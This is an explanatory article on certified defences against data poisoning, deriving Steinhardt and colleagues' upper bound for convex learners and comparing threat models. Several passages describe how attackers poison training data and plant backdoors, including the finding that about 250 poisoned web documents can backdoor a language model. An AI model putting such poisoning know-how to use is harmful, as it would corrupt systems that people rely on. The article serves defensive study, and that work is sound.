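# Certified defences against data poisoning: what the bounds for convex learners prove and why they do not cover deep networks

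## Data poisoning and what a certified defence promises

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data to damage the resulting model. It is possible because many machine-learning systems train on data from unvetted users. Spam filters learn from the messages that users flag, and recommendation engines learn from their ratings and reviews, so anyone who can open an account can contribute training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston et al., 2020) describes a simple case in which users can trick a filter into letting a particular message through by flagging legitimate mail as spam and spam as legitimate.

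A certified defence is a training method with a proof that, whatever an attacker does within a stated budget, the harm stays below a limit the defender can compute. This limit is called the certificate. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gave an early result of this kind for classifiers with a convex training loss.

### Training as minimisation

A training set is a list of points (x, y). The input x is a list of numbers called features, and the label y is here either +1 or −1. For a spam filter, x might record which words an e-mail contains, with y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for everything else.

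A linear classifier has a list of weights θ, one for each feature. It classifies an input x by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results to get the score ⟨θ,x⟩. The sign of the score is the prediction. If the word "prize" has weight 2 and "meeting" has weight −1.5, an e-mail with both words (and no others that carry weight) scores 0.5, which is positive, so the filter marks it as spam.

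A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly a model with weights θ does on one point (x, y). The training algorithm looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over the training set, often with an added penalty on large weights (regularisation). The defender wants a low test loss, which is the expected loss on new points from the same source. Nobody has those points at training time, so the algorithm uses the training loss as a proxy.

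The natural thing to minimise would be the 0–1 error, the share of points that the classifier gets wrong. Unfortunately it is very awkward to minimise. A small change in the weights usually leaves every prediction as it was, and then at some threshold one of them flips, so the error gives almost no hint of which direction is an improvement. The usual remedy is to minimise a smoother quantity that lies above the 0–1 error. For a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier, that quantity is the hinge loss:

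ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,x⟩)

The product y⟨θ,x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The e-mail with score 0.5 has a hinge loss of 0.5 if it is spam, because the filter is only narrowly right, and 1.5 if it is legitimate. The loss is zero when the prediction is right and the score has a magnitude of at least 1.

Every wrong prediction has a hinge loss of at least 1, and no prediction has a loss below 0, so the average hinge loss is never smaller than the 0–1 error. If the average hinge loss on some set of points is 0.07, the classifier gets at most 7% of them wrong. A proof that limits the average hinge loss therefore also limits the error. However, a high hinge loss does not imply many mistakes. As lecture notes from Princeton University point out, failing to find a classifier with a small surrogate loss, such as hinge loss, does not show that none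 exists with a small 0–1 error.

The hinge loss is also unbounded. A legitimate e-mail with a score of 99 contributes a loss of 100, as much as a hundred points on the decision boundary combined. An attacker can therefore change the weights substantially by planting a single point in an extreme position.

In exchange, the hinge loss is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl, possibly a flat-bottomed one. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Suppose some θ were lower than all its neighbours but a still lower θ′ existed far away. The line from θ to θ′ would slope downhill from the start, and the graph lies on or below that line, so θ would have lower neighbours, which is a contradiction. Sums of convex functions are also convex, so an attacker who adds points to the training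 set changes the total loss but cannot make it non-convex. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) calls it reasonable to assume that the defender finds the global minimum of a convex loss. Under that assumption, one can reason about the outcome of training from the data alone, ignoring where the algorithm started and the order in which it read the points. The training loss of a neural network is not convex.

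### The attacker and the defender

Steinhardt and colleagues set the problem up as a game between two players.

1. The game starts with n clean points, drawn from the true source of the data.
2. The attacker looks at them and adds εn points of any kind, where ε is the poison fraction. With 10,000 clean points and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 300.
3. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which points are which, discards those that look like outliers, and trains on the rest.
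4. The defender pays the test loss of the resulting model. The attacker wants this loss to be as high as possible.

The filter in step 3 is needed because the hinge loss is unbounded. Steinhardt and colleagues say that a defender who trains on all the data is "doomed to failure", since in some cases a single poisoned point can change the model arbitrarily. One natural filter removes every point too far from the average of its class. The points that pass make up the feasible set F, so the attacker can do damage only with points in F.

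The attacker can add points but cannot change existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to systems that constantly take in new data, such as product reviews or insurance claims, where an attacker would have to break into the system to alter existing records. Other work makes different assumptions, and a certificate for one kind of tampering does not automatically cover another.

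In this game, the attacker knows the clean data, the filter and the training algorithm. Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the test set as well. Real attackers seldom know this much, but the assumption follows a rule of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set down in 1883, that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Determined attackers can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. An attacker can also plausibly know the test set. Koh and colleagues imagine someone who wants a fake-news classifier to pass every page from one website. That attacker picks the pages, and so knows the test cases before the defender does.

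Another reason to assume a fully informed attacker is that such an attacker can do anything an ignorant one can, so a limit that holds against the informed attacker holds against every attacker with the same budget. That limit may be far above what any real attacker would achieve. The assumption removes limits only on the attacker's knowledge. The attacker still cannot change the clean points, the training code or the inputs that the finished model receives.

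### Three things an attacker may want

An *indiscriminate* attack aims to raise the average test error. For example, a competitor might flood a spam filter's training data with mislabelled mail until the filter is so unreliable that people switch it off. Steinhardt and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack, and it is the only goal their game covers. This goal is hard to achieve because the attacker has to shift predictions across much of the data while controlling only a small fraction of the training set.

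A *targeted* attack aims to change the prediction on chosen inputs. A spammer might want their own messages to reach the inbox and not care what happens to other mail. Koh and colleagues note that such attacks need less control over the training data, so they are easier to carry out. They are also harder to notice, because the average error hardly changes.

In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose the attacker adds photographs of people wearing a particular style of sunglasses to a face-recognition system's training set, all labelled with the name of someone who has access to a building. The model may then identify anyone wearing those sunglasses as that person, and work normally on everyone else. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) uses the same three categories. Koh and colleagues treat the backdoor as a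 special case of the targeted attack, which is defensible, but *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out a practical difference. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the input in order to place the trigger.

The test loss in the game above is an average over ordinary inputs, which contain no trigger, so a model with a working backdoor can have a very low test loss. A certificate that bounds this loss therefore does not rule out a backdoor.

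### Why surviving known attacks proves little

Testing a defence against known attacks gives only a lower bound on the damage that poisoning can do. An evaluator can poison a clean dataset with every published method and report the worst result, but an untried attack might do more damage, and the experiment does not show how much more. When an attack fails, the reason may be that the attack was poor rather than that the defence is strong.

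Koh and colleagues tested existing poisoning methods against five common outlier filters, and none of the methods got past them. They then designed three new attacks with the filters in mind, and these got past the same filters.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never tested them against an attacker who knows the defence. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) argues that many evaluations of language models use unoptimised poison and can drastically underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

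An attack that works gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage. A certificate gives an upper bound, which also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. When the two bounds are close together, the defender knows the worst-case damage for that attack budget almost exactly. A large gap means that either the attack is weak or the proof is loose, and it takes more work to find out which.

The ceiling holds only for the stated budget and training procedure, and under the proof's assumptions. The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues is approximate because it requires the training loss to be close to the test loss and the filter to do little harm to the clean data. They also stress that the bound is a tool for judging a defence at the design stage. Calculating it requires the clean data by itself, and a defender who had that at deployment could simply train on it.

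In software verification, a certification method is *sound* if it never certifies something false, and *complete* if it also certifies everything that is true. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to poisoning. Soundness is indispensable, because an unsound certificate guarantees nothing. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always bounds the error at 100% is sound but useless. Most practical methods are sound and incomplete. They overestimate what the attacker can do because the overestimate is easier to compute, and the resulting limit can be too high to be useful. An incomplete method's failure to certify a model therefore does not prove that an attack exists. A complete method would settle the matter, but it usually requires far more computation.

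### A limit on the average, or a guarantee for one prediction

Certificates also differ in what they limit. The one from 2017 limits the average test loss. Suppose such a certificate shows that no attacker within the budget can push a spam filter's error above 5%. The filter may still get 500 out of 10,000 e-mails wrong, and those 500 could include every message from one spammer. Rosenfeld and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier certified defences, which covered the test distribution as a whole but no particular test point. They add that a guarantee for each individual is better for decisions about loans or parole.

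They proposed a *pointwise* certificate instead. It guarantees that a single prediction would have been the same if an attacker had changed up to a certain number of training points (training labels, in their application). That number is the certified radius. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses a more general form of the definition. It treats the training set and the test input together as one object w, and calls a predictor g robust at w if g(w) = g(w′) for every w′ that the attacker could produce from w within the budget. Since the attacker may also alter the test input, within limits, the definition can cover backdoors, which the average test loss does not capture.

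A pointwise certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a filter that marks every e-mail as spam, whatever its training data, has an unlimited certified radius on every e-mail. Researchers therefore usually measure the share of test points on which the prediction is both correct and certified. This share is a lower bound on accuracy, even if the attacker poisons the training set differently for each test point. Pointwise certificates can therefore bound the average error, but a bound on the average error does not guarantee any single prediction unless it is low enough to rule out even one mistake.

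The 2017 certificate bounds average loss, and its proof relies on convexity, which deep networks and language models lack. Which of its premises fail for these models, and what other guarantees can they have, perhaps weaker or about something other than average loss?

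## How the attacker's budget is counted

Steinhardt and colleagues can describe the attacker's budget with a single number, ε, because their attacker can only add points. Other proofs let the attacker change the training data in other ways and count those changes differently, so two certificates for 1% poison may cover quite different attackers.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker with access to the stored data may delete points as well as insert them. Replacing a point is a deletion plus an insertion. A dishonest annotator could flip a label, which is a replacement that leaves the features unchanged. An attacker may also keep the label and change the features slightly, for example by altering the pixels of a photograph too little for anyone to notice. A backdoor attacker usually has to alter the test input as well as the training data.

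Rose and Oprea cover several of these moves with a "threat vector" of four limits, (m_p, ε_f, ε_l, ε_te):

- m_p is the number of training points that the attacker may alter.
- ε_f is the distance by which the attacker may move the features of each altered point.
- ε_l is the same for its label. Usually 0 means that the label must stay and 1 means that any label is allowed.
- ε_te is the distance by which the attacker may move the test input.

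Older threat models are special cases. With ε_f = 0, ε_l = 1 and ε_te = 0, the attacker can only flip labels. If ε_f is infinite and ε_l = 1, the attacker can rewrite m_p points completely. A backdoor attacker who keeps the labels correct has ε_l = 0 and nonzero ε_f and ε_te. The limits also interact, since a prediction may withstand many slightly altered points but only a few fully rewritten ones. Rose and Oprea therefore prefer to map the whole region of threat vectors that a prediction withstands, whereas earlier work usually gave one radius.

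This is the most general form so far, but it does not cover the 2017 game, because Rose and Oprea's attacker can replace training points but cannot insert or delete any. A defender who suspects insertions can still use such a certificate on the data as received. It shows that the prediction would be the same if the m_p suspect points had been honest, but not that it would be the same without them.

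For a change to a data point, ℓ₀ is the number of features that change, ℓ₁ is the sum of the sizes of the changes, ℓ₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one feature. A handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so if the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, the ℓ₂ distance can reach √784 × 0.1 = 2.8. Some certificates limit the total ℓ₂ distance over the whole training set. If m_p points each move by ε_f, that total is √m_p × ε_f, so a hundred images that each move by 1 give a total of 10.

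These conversions give certificates that are valid but looser than necessary, because they must cover attacks that the original budget ruled out. For example, a total distance of 10 also lets the attacker move a single image by 10. A small ℓ₂ budget cannot be usefully converted into a limit on the number of changed pixels, because the attacker can alter every pixel by a tiny amount.

### Converting one count into another

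Steinhardt and colleagues measure ε relative to the clean data. One of their datasets has 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, so ε = 0.3 means about 3,902 inserted images. The combined set then has 16,909 images, of which the attacker supplied 23%. If β is the attacker's share of the combined set, the conversion is

β = ε/(1 + ε) and ε = β/(1 − β).

The difference between ε and the attacker's share of the data is small for small budgets (ε = 0.03 gives a share of 2.9%), but at ε = 1 the attacker supplies half the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses the same conversion for language models but counts tokens, the word fragments that these models process. If the poisoned documents are longer than average, their share of tokens is larger than their share of documents.

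*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead uses the symmetric difference, the number of points that are in the clean set or the poisoned set but not in both. An insertion or deletion counts as one change, while a replacement or label flip counts as two because it removes one point and adds another. The table applies the different counts to 300 altered points in a clean set of 10,000.

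| Attack | Poisoned share of the final set | Symmetric difference | m_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 300 points | 2.9% | 300 | outside the model |
| Delete 300 points | 0% | 300 | outside the model |
| Replace 300 points | 3% | 600 | 300 |
| Flip 300 labels | 3% | 600 | 300 |

A certified radius of nine under symmetric difference covers nine insertions but only four replacements, because each replacement counts as a deletion and an insertion. In their separate method for label flips, Levine and Feizi count each flip as one.

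A bound for insertions does not carry over to replacements. An attacker who replaces 300 of 10,000 clean points also chooses which 9,700 remain. The defender computed the bound on all 10,000, and the classifier's accuracy may have depended on the 300 that were removed.

### A fraction or an absolute number

Earlier work on poisoning the initial training of language models usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, object that this is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. Their smallest model trains on about 12 billion tokens and their largest on 260 billion. Their poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 0.1% is roughly 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. They kept the number of documents constant instead.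 The 250 documents in their main experiments make up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

An absolute number is the more natural budget for an attacker on the open web, because the attacker pays for each page or comment and has no influence on how much other text the developer collects. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training data. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set has to post on about 190,000 pages. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages to allow for a lower chance, and describes that as feasible with automated commenting.

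A tiny fraction of a dataset can also be a large number of examples. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60. The dataset has some 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

When the attacker is a data contractor, a fraction describes the budget well. If a developer buys a tenth of its fine-tuning data (the smaller set of examples used to adjust a trained model) from one firm, that firm controls a tenth of the set whether the set has ten thousand examples or a million. The budget of a single dishonest employee at the firm is better counted as an absolute number, because one person can write only so many examples in a working day. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrating contractors as a possible route of attack but add that its feasibility is less well studied.

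### The limit that Kearns and Li proved

In the *malicious noise* model, each training point independently has a probability β of falling under the attacker's control, and the attacker may replace such a point with anything. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that under this model no learner can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β) for every possible source of data, however large the sample.

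By the conversion above, β/(1 − β) equals ε. The coin picks points at random, so the remaining clean points are still a fair sample, and the attacker has in effect added εn points to them. The attacker in the 2017 game also sees all the clean data beforehand, which can only help the attacker. For large samples, the limit therefore applies to that game too.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short proof with only two inputs. In e-mail terms, suppose that 97% of mail is easy to classify and the other 3% is copies of one newsletter. The defender does not know whether the newsletter is spam.

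1. If it is spam, 1,000 clean e-mails contain about 30 copies of it, marked as spam. An attacker with ε = 0.03 adds 30 copies marked as legitimate.
2. If it is legitimate, the clean data contain 30 copies marked as legitimate, and the attacker adds 30 marked as spam.
3. The defender receives the same 1,030 e-mails in both cases, so the same training method produces the same filter.
4. Whichever way that filter classifies the newsletter, in one of the two cases it gets 3% of all mail wrong.

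More data would not help, because 300 copies against 300 are no more informative than 30 against 30. Leslie Valiant, who introduced malicious noise in 1985, had already suspected that learning might be "only feasible with very low error rates" (quoted in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, 2025).

Step 4 has a loophole for randomised filters. A filter that tosses a coin for each copy of the newsletter misclassifies about half the copies in either case, which is 1.5% of all mail. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) constructs a randomised learner whose error comes as close as desired to half the Kearns–Li limit, given enough data. Earlier work had shown that no learner can do better than half. The full limit of ε therefore holds only for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, as the linear classifiers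 of 2017 do.

The limit is higher if the attacker can choose which points to replace, which theorists call *nasty noise*. Suppose the newsletter makes up 6% of the mail, so that 1,000 e-mails contain 60 copies, and the attacker flips the labels of 30 of them. The defender again sees 30 copies with each label, but a wrong guess now misclassifies 6% of all mail, although the attacker altered only 3% of the points. In general, an attacker who replaces a chosen share η of the sample can force an error of 2η, or 1.5η if the classifier may randomise and must work for any source of data. This supports Levine and Feizi's way of counting, in which a replacement is two changes. Thirty insertions are 30 changes and force an error of 3%, while thirty replacements are 60 changes and force 6%.

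The factor of two assumes that the learner has unlimited computing time. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap can be arbitrarily large when computing time is limited, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. For any factor, such as 1,000, there are learning problems that a fast algorithm can solve to high accuracy when the corrupted points are chosen at random. If the attacker chooses the points, no fast algorithm reaches 51% accuracy on the same problems, even when the attacker may corrupt only a thousandth as many.

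### Why a certificate can be far below ε

For the images of 1s and 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues certify a loss below 0.1 at ε = 0.3, while the Kearns–Li limit is 0.3. These results are compatible because the limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible source of data, while the certificate covers one dataset with one filter. The newsletter attack works because the defender cannot tell two possible worlds apart. Steinhardt and colleagues compute their certificate from the clean data, so they already know which world they are in, and a defence can do well there even if it would fail in the other.

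Their oracle filter has the same advantage because it is built from the true class means, which the defender in the newsletter story doesn't know. If the newsletter falls among the spam when measured against those means, the filter may well discard the copies marked as legitimate.

The digits are also a much easier case than the one in the proof. To force an error of 0.3, the attack needs a single input that makes up 30% of the data and whose label is in doubt. No image of a 1 or a 7 comes close to that. Blanc shows that without inputs that common, even deterministic classifiers can reduce their error to half the limit. That is still 0.15 here, so the rest of the gap has to come from the particular dataset and filter.

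The error can also end up far above ε. Blanc notes that if a perfect classifier exists, a learner that minimises the number of training mistakes keeps its error close to ε. A support vector machine minimises hinge loss instead and has no such protection without a filter. A low limit on average error also does not rule out backdoors. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, the limit would be about 0.00016%, yet 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

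### Many accounts, copies and epochs

The attacker's budget is measured in data points rather than people, and the 2017 game does not limit how many accounts one person can open. Suppose a mail provider has 10,000 accounts and believes that at most 1% are malicious. If the 9,900 honest users flag ten messages each and the 100 malicious accounts flag 500 each, there are 50,000 poisoned points and 99,000 clean ones, so ε is about 0.5. A certificate for ε = 0.01 would still be correct, but it would not cover this attack.

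The provider could cap each account at ten messages, which brings ε back to about 0.01. With this cap, a certificate for 300 points covers 30 accounts. It covers 30 people only if nobody can open a second account.

Neural networks are often trained for several epochs, or full passes over the data. A poisoned document present for four epochs contributes to the model's weight updates four times, but Sosnin and colleagues count it as one change. Their proof has a single yes-or-no variable for each training point and follows the whole training run, so it includes the effect of the repeats. The number of epochs does not matter for a learner that finds the exact minimum of a convex loss, because that minimum depends only on the training set.

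If the attacker gets a hundred copies of a document into the data, Steinhardt and colleagues would count a hundred points, since each copy adds its own term to the loss. Levine and Feizi treat the training data as a set, so exact copies count as one element. If the attacker changes one character in each copy so that all of them differ, they count as a hundred elements.

For neural networks, the timing of poisoned samples may matter as well as their number. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. They suspect that the weights must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times before the model learns the behaviour the attacker wants. If they are right, one document used in four epochs could do more harm than four copies in one batch, even though it uses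 a quarter of the budget.

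## The upper bound for convex losses, step by step

To certify their defender, Steinhardt and colleagues have to bound the test loss for every set of εn points that the attacker might add. Finding the worst attack directly is intractable in general, because the attacker would have to train a new model for every candidate set. The derivation replaces this problem with one that a computer can solve, but doing so introduces two approximations and some slack.

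### The filter and the feasible set

The sphere and slab filters both start from the class means. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average inputs of the positive and negative classes, and let μ_y be the mean of the class that a point's label y claims. The *sphere* filter keeps the points that lie within a distance r_y of that mean:

F_sphere = {(x, y) : ‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ r_y}

The *slab* filter looks only at a point's position along the line through the two means:

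F_slab = {(x, y) : |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_₋y⟩| ≤ s_y}

Here μ_₋y is the mean of the opposite class. The slab score on the left of the inequality is the point's distance from its class mean, measured along the line through the two means, multiplied by the distance between those means.

Suppose the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with r = 3 and s = 2 for both classes. The point (1, 5) with label +1 has a slab score of 0 because its first coordinate matches that of its class mean, but the sphere filter discards it because it is 5 away from that mean. The point (−1, 0) with label +1 is a typical negative example with the wrong label. It is 2 away from the positive mean, so it passes the sphere filter, but its slab score is 2 × 2 = 4, so the slab filter discards it. Steinhardt and colleagues use both filters, so their feasible set F is the set of points that pass both. Koh and colleagues later found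 that the slab filter lowered the test error their attacks could reach by a few percentage points on every dataset they tried.

The derivation below requires a fixed filter, meaning that the poison has no influence on F. The oracle filter is fixed because it uses the true class means. A defender could build some fixed filters in practice. For example, Steinhardt and colleagues describe one that accepts only documents made up of words on an approved list. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), the defender fits the sphere and slab filters to an initial clean dataset that the attacker cannot alter.

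### From the test loss to the minimax loss

Write D_c for the clean data, D_p for the poison, and L(θ; S) for the total loss of a model θ on a set of points S. The defender chooses θ from all weight vectors of length at most ρ. Two models appear in the derivation:

- θ̂ is the real defender's model. It minimises the loss on the clean and poisoned points that pass the filter.
- θ̃ is the model of an idealised defender, who filters the poison but keeps all the clean data.

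The bound on the real defender's test loss then takes three steps.

**(i)** The test loss of θ̂ is approximately its average loss on the clean training data, (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c). This is the concentration assumption, which a later section examines.

**(ii)** The clean loss is at most the loss on the clean data plus the surviving poison:

(1/n) L(θ̂; D_c) ≤ (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

This is a theorem. The hinge loss is never negative, so adding points to a set cannot lower the total.

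**(iii)** The right-hand side is approximately the loss of the idealised model on the same points, (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F)). This approximation assumes that discarding the clean points outside F does little harm.

The idealised model minimises exactly the loss that now appears in the formula, so one can write that loss as a minimum over θ. The attacker picks the poison that makes the minimum as high as possible and gains nothing from points outside F, since the filter removes them. The result is the minimax loss:

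M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

Writing it this way is exact if the defender really finds the minimum.

M divides the total loss by the number of clean points, not by the size of the combined set. If 1,000 clean points have a total loss of 50 and 100 poisoned points have a total loss of 30, the loss in the formula is 80/1,000 = 0.08. Koh and colleagues write the same quantity as (1 + ε) times the average over the combined set. They also add a penalty on large weights. The penalty is never negative, so step (ii) still holds, but the bound then includes the penalty too.

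### Letting the attacker move second

M is still hard to compute because the defender's best θ depends on the whole set of poison. The way around this is to swap the order of moves, so that the defender commits to a θ and the attacker then chooses poison against it. This can only help the attacker. Take any model θ′ and any poison D′. The lowest loss that a model can achieve on the clean data with D′ is at most the loss of θ′ on those points, which in turn is at most the loss of θ′ under the worst poison for it. Since this holds for every pair,

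M ≤ min over θ of max over D_p ⊆ F of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

The inequality holds for any function of two variables and does not need convexity.

After the swap, the attacker's problem is easy. For a fixed θ, the loss on the poison is a sum of εn terms, one for each poisoned point, and moving one point does not change the loss on another. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately. Every term has the same maximum, so an optimal attack is εn copies of the single worst point in F. Dividing by n leaves ε times the loss on that point:

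U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

This step relies on the filter being fixed. If the defender computed the class means from the poisoned data, moving one point would change F for all the others, and placing all the poisoned points at a single location might no longer be optimal.

U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every θ, so anyone can check a claimed bound by taking the stated θ, averaging its loss over the clean data and finding one worst point. At θ = 0 every point has a hinge loss of 1, so U(0) = 1 + ε. The best bound is therefore at most 1 + ε, and a bound of 1 or more does not limit the error rate.

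To find the worst point for the hinge loss, one looks for the lowest value of y⟨θ,x⟩ in F. With the sphere and slab filters this is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which the defender solves once for each label. With the sphere filter alone there is a formula. The attacker starts at the class mean and moves a distance r_y in the direction that lowers y⟨θ,x⟩ fastest, which gives a loss of

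max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖).

The last term grows with the length of θ, so large weights let the attacker increase the loss more. Small weights leave the clean points with scores near zero and hence with a loss near 1. Minimising U(θ) balances these two effects.

F can be hard to search, for example when the features of a text are word counts, which must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues drop that requirement when they compute the upper bound. This enlarges F, so the maximum cannot fall, and the bound remains valid but may be looser.

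One worst point is enough while θ stays fixed, but the attacker may need more than one location once the learner responds to the poison. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one for each class, can produce any model that a larger set of poisoned points can produce. Their theorem covers support vector machines and logistic regression (a similar linear classifier with a smoother loss), provided that the feasible points of each class form a convex set. But the two-point attack may require fractional copies of the points. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) point out in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that the theorem therefore does not justify limiting an attacker to two locations when the number of poisoned points in each class is a fixed whole number.

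### An example with one feature

Suppose half the clean points have x = y = +1 and the other half have x = y = −1. The classifier has a single weight θ, limited to the range from −2 to 2 (any limit of at least 1 gives the same results). A sphere filter around the true class means keeps points with |x − y| ≤ r. The poison fraction is ε = 0.1.

Every clean point has yx = 1, so the clean loss is max(0, 1 − θ). When θ is positive, the worst feasible point has the lowest possible yx, which is 1 − r. With r = 1.5, for instance, the attacker can use x = −0.5 with label +1. For r of at least 1 and θ between 0 and 1,

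U(θ) = (1 − θ) + ε(1 + (r − 1)θ).

Raising θ from 0 to 1 lowers the clean part at a rate of 1 and raises the poison part at a rate of ε(r − 1). If ε(r − 1) is below 1, U falls until θ = 1, where it equals εr. Beyond that point the clean loss is zero, so U rises with the poison part. If ε(r − 1) is above 1, the lowest value is U(0) = 1 + ε. Negative weights give a higher U in both cases. With ε = 0.1, the minimum moves from θ = 1 to θ = 0 when r passes 11.

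The last column of the table gives the highest clean loss that any attack can really cause.

| r | ε(r − 1) | Lowest U(θ) | Reached at | True worst clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | θ = 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | θ = 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | θ = 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 1.1 | θ = 0 | about 1.1 |

For r = 1.5, the certificate allows a loss of 0.15, but no attack does any harm. While θ is below 1, raising it lowers the clean loss at a rate of 1, and the poison can offset at most 0.05 of that. The learner therefore always reaches a θ of at least 1, where the clean loss is zero. The 0.15 comes entirely from the poison, which has a loss of 1.5 and a weight of 0.1. By r = 10, the bound has risen to 1.0 and certifies nothing, although attacks still do no harm.

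For r = 12 the high bound is justified. The attacker can add one poisoned point for every ten clean ones, all at x = −10.1 with label +1. The learner then does best with θ ≈ −0.099, which gives the poison zero loss but misclassifies every clean point, for a clean loss of about 1.099.

### The online algorithm

When the model has hundreds of weights, no formula gives the minimum of U. Steinhardt and colleagues find it with an online learning algorithm, which updates its model after each new data point. Here the attacker supplies those points.

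1. Start with θ = 0 and an empty list of poison.
2. Find the worst point in F for the current θ and add it to the list.
3. Compute U(θ) and record the lowest value so far, U*.
4. Compute the gradient of the average clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new point. The gradient is the direction in which this sum rises fastest.
5. Add the gradient to a running total of all gradients so far. The new θ points in the opposite direction to this total, with a length that depends on a step size η and never exceeds ρ.
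6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the list has εn points.

The algorithm outputs the upper bound U* and the list, which is a candidate attack. The total loss of a model trained on the clean data plus this list, divided by n, is a lower bound on M because M is the maximum over all attacks.

In the example with r = 1.5, 1,000 clean points and η = 1, all points tie for the highest loss at θ = 0, so we assume the algorithm picks one with yx = −0.5. The gradient is −1 from the clean data and +0.05 from the poison, which moves θ to 0.95 and then to 1.9. The clean loss is now zero and only the poison contributes to the gradient, so θ falls by 0.05 per round and reaches 1 after 18 more rounds. U goes from 1.1 to 0.1975 and 0.195, then down to 0.15. θ overshoots again in later rounds, but U* stays at 0.15, the lowest value found. The candidate attack is 100 points with yx = −0.5. A model trained on the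 clean data and this attack has θ = 1 and a loss of 0.15, so M is exactly 0.15.

### Proposition 1: how far apart the two bounds can be

The upper and lower bounds coincide in the example, and Proposition 1 of Steinhardt and colleagues limits the gap in general. It uses the notion of *regret*. In round t, the learner holds a model θ_t and then receives the worst point (x_t, y_t) for that model. Its loss in that round is f_t(θ_t), where

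f_t(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t).

The regret is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single θ, chosen with hindsight. If D_p is the candidate attack and θ̃ the model trained on D_c ∪ D_p, the proposition states that

(1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) ≤ M ≤ U*, and

U* − (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn).

The proof compares two averages over the εn rounds.

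1. Since (x_t, y_t) is the worst point for θ_t, the learner's loss in round t is U(θ_t). The average of these values is at least U*, which is the lowest of them.
2. The best single θ in hindsight minimises the average of the f_t. Each poisoned point enters that average with a weight of ε/(εn) = 1/n, the same weight as a clean point. The minimum is therefore (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p), the loss after training on the candidate attack.
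3. The average regret is the difference between the two averages, so it is at least the gap between U* and the candidate attack's loss.

In the example, the average regret over the 100 rounds is about 0.033, so the proposition guarantees a gap of at most about 0.033. The true gap is zero.

For convex losses, many algorithms have an average regret that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Steinhardt and colleagues give a regret bound for their algorithm. With a suitable step size, its average regret falls in proportion to 1/√(εn), and in many cases faster. The number of rounds equals the number of poisoned points, so the guarantee is weaker for small budgets. With 13,007 clean images, ε = 0.3 allows 3,902 rounds, while ε = 0.01 allows only 130 and makes the guaranteed gap roughly five times as large.

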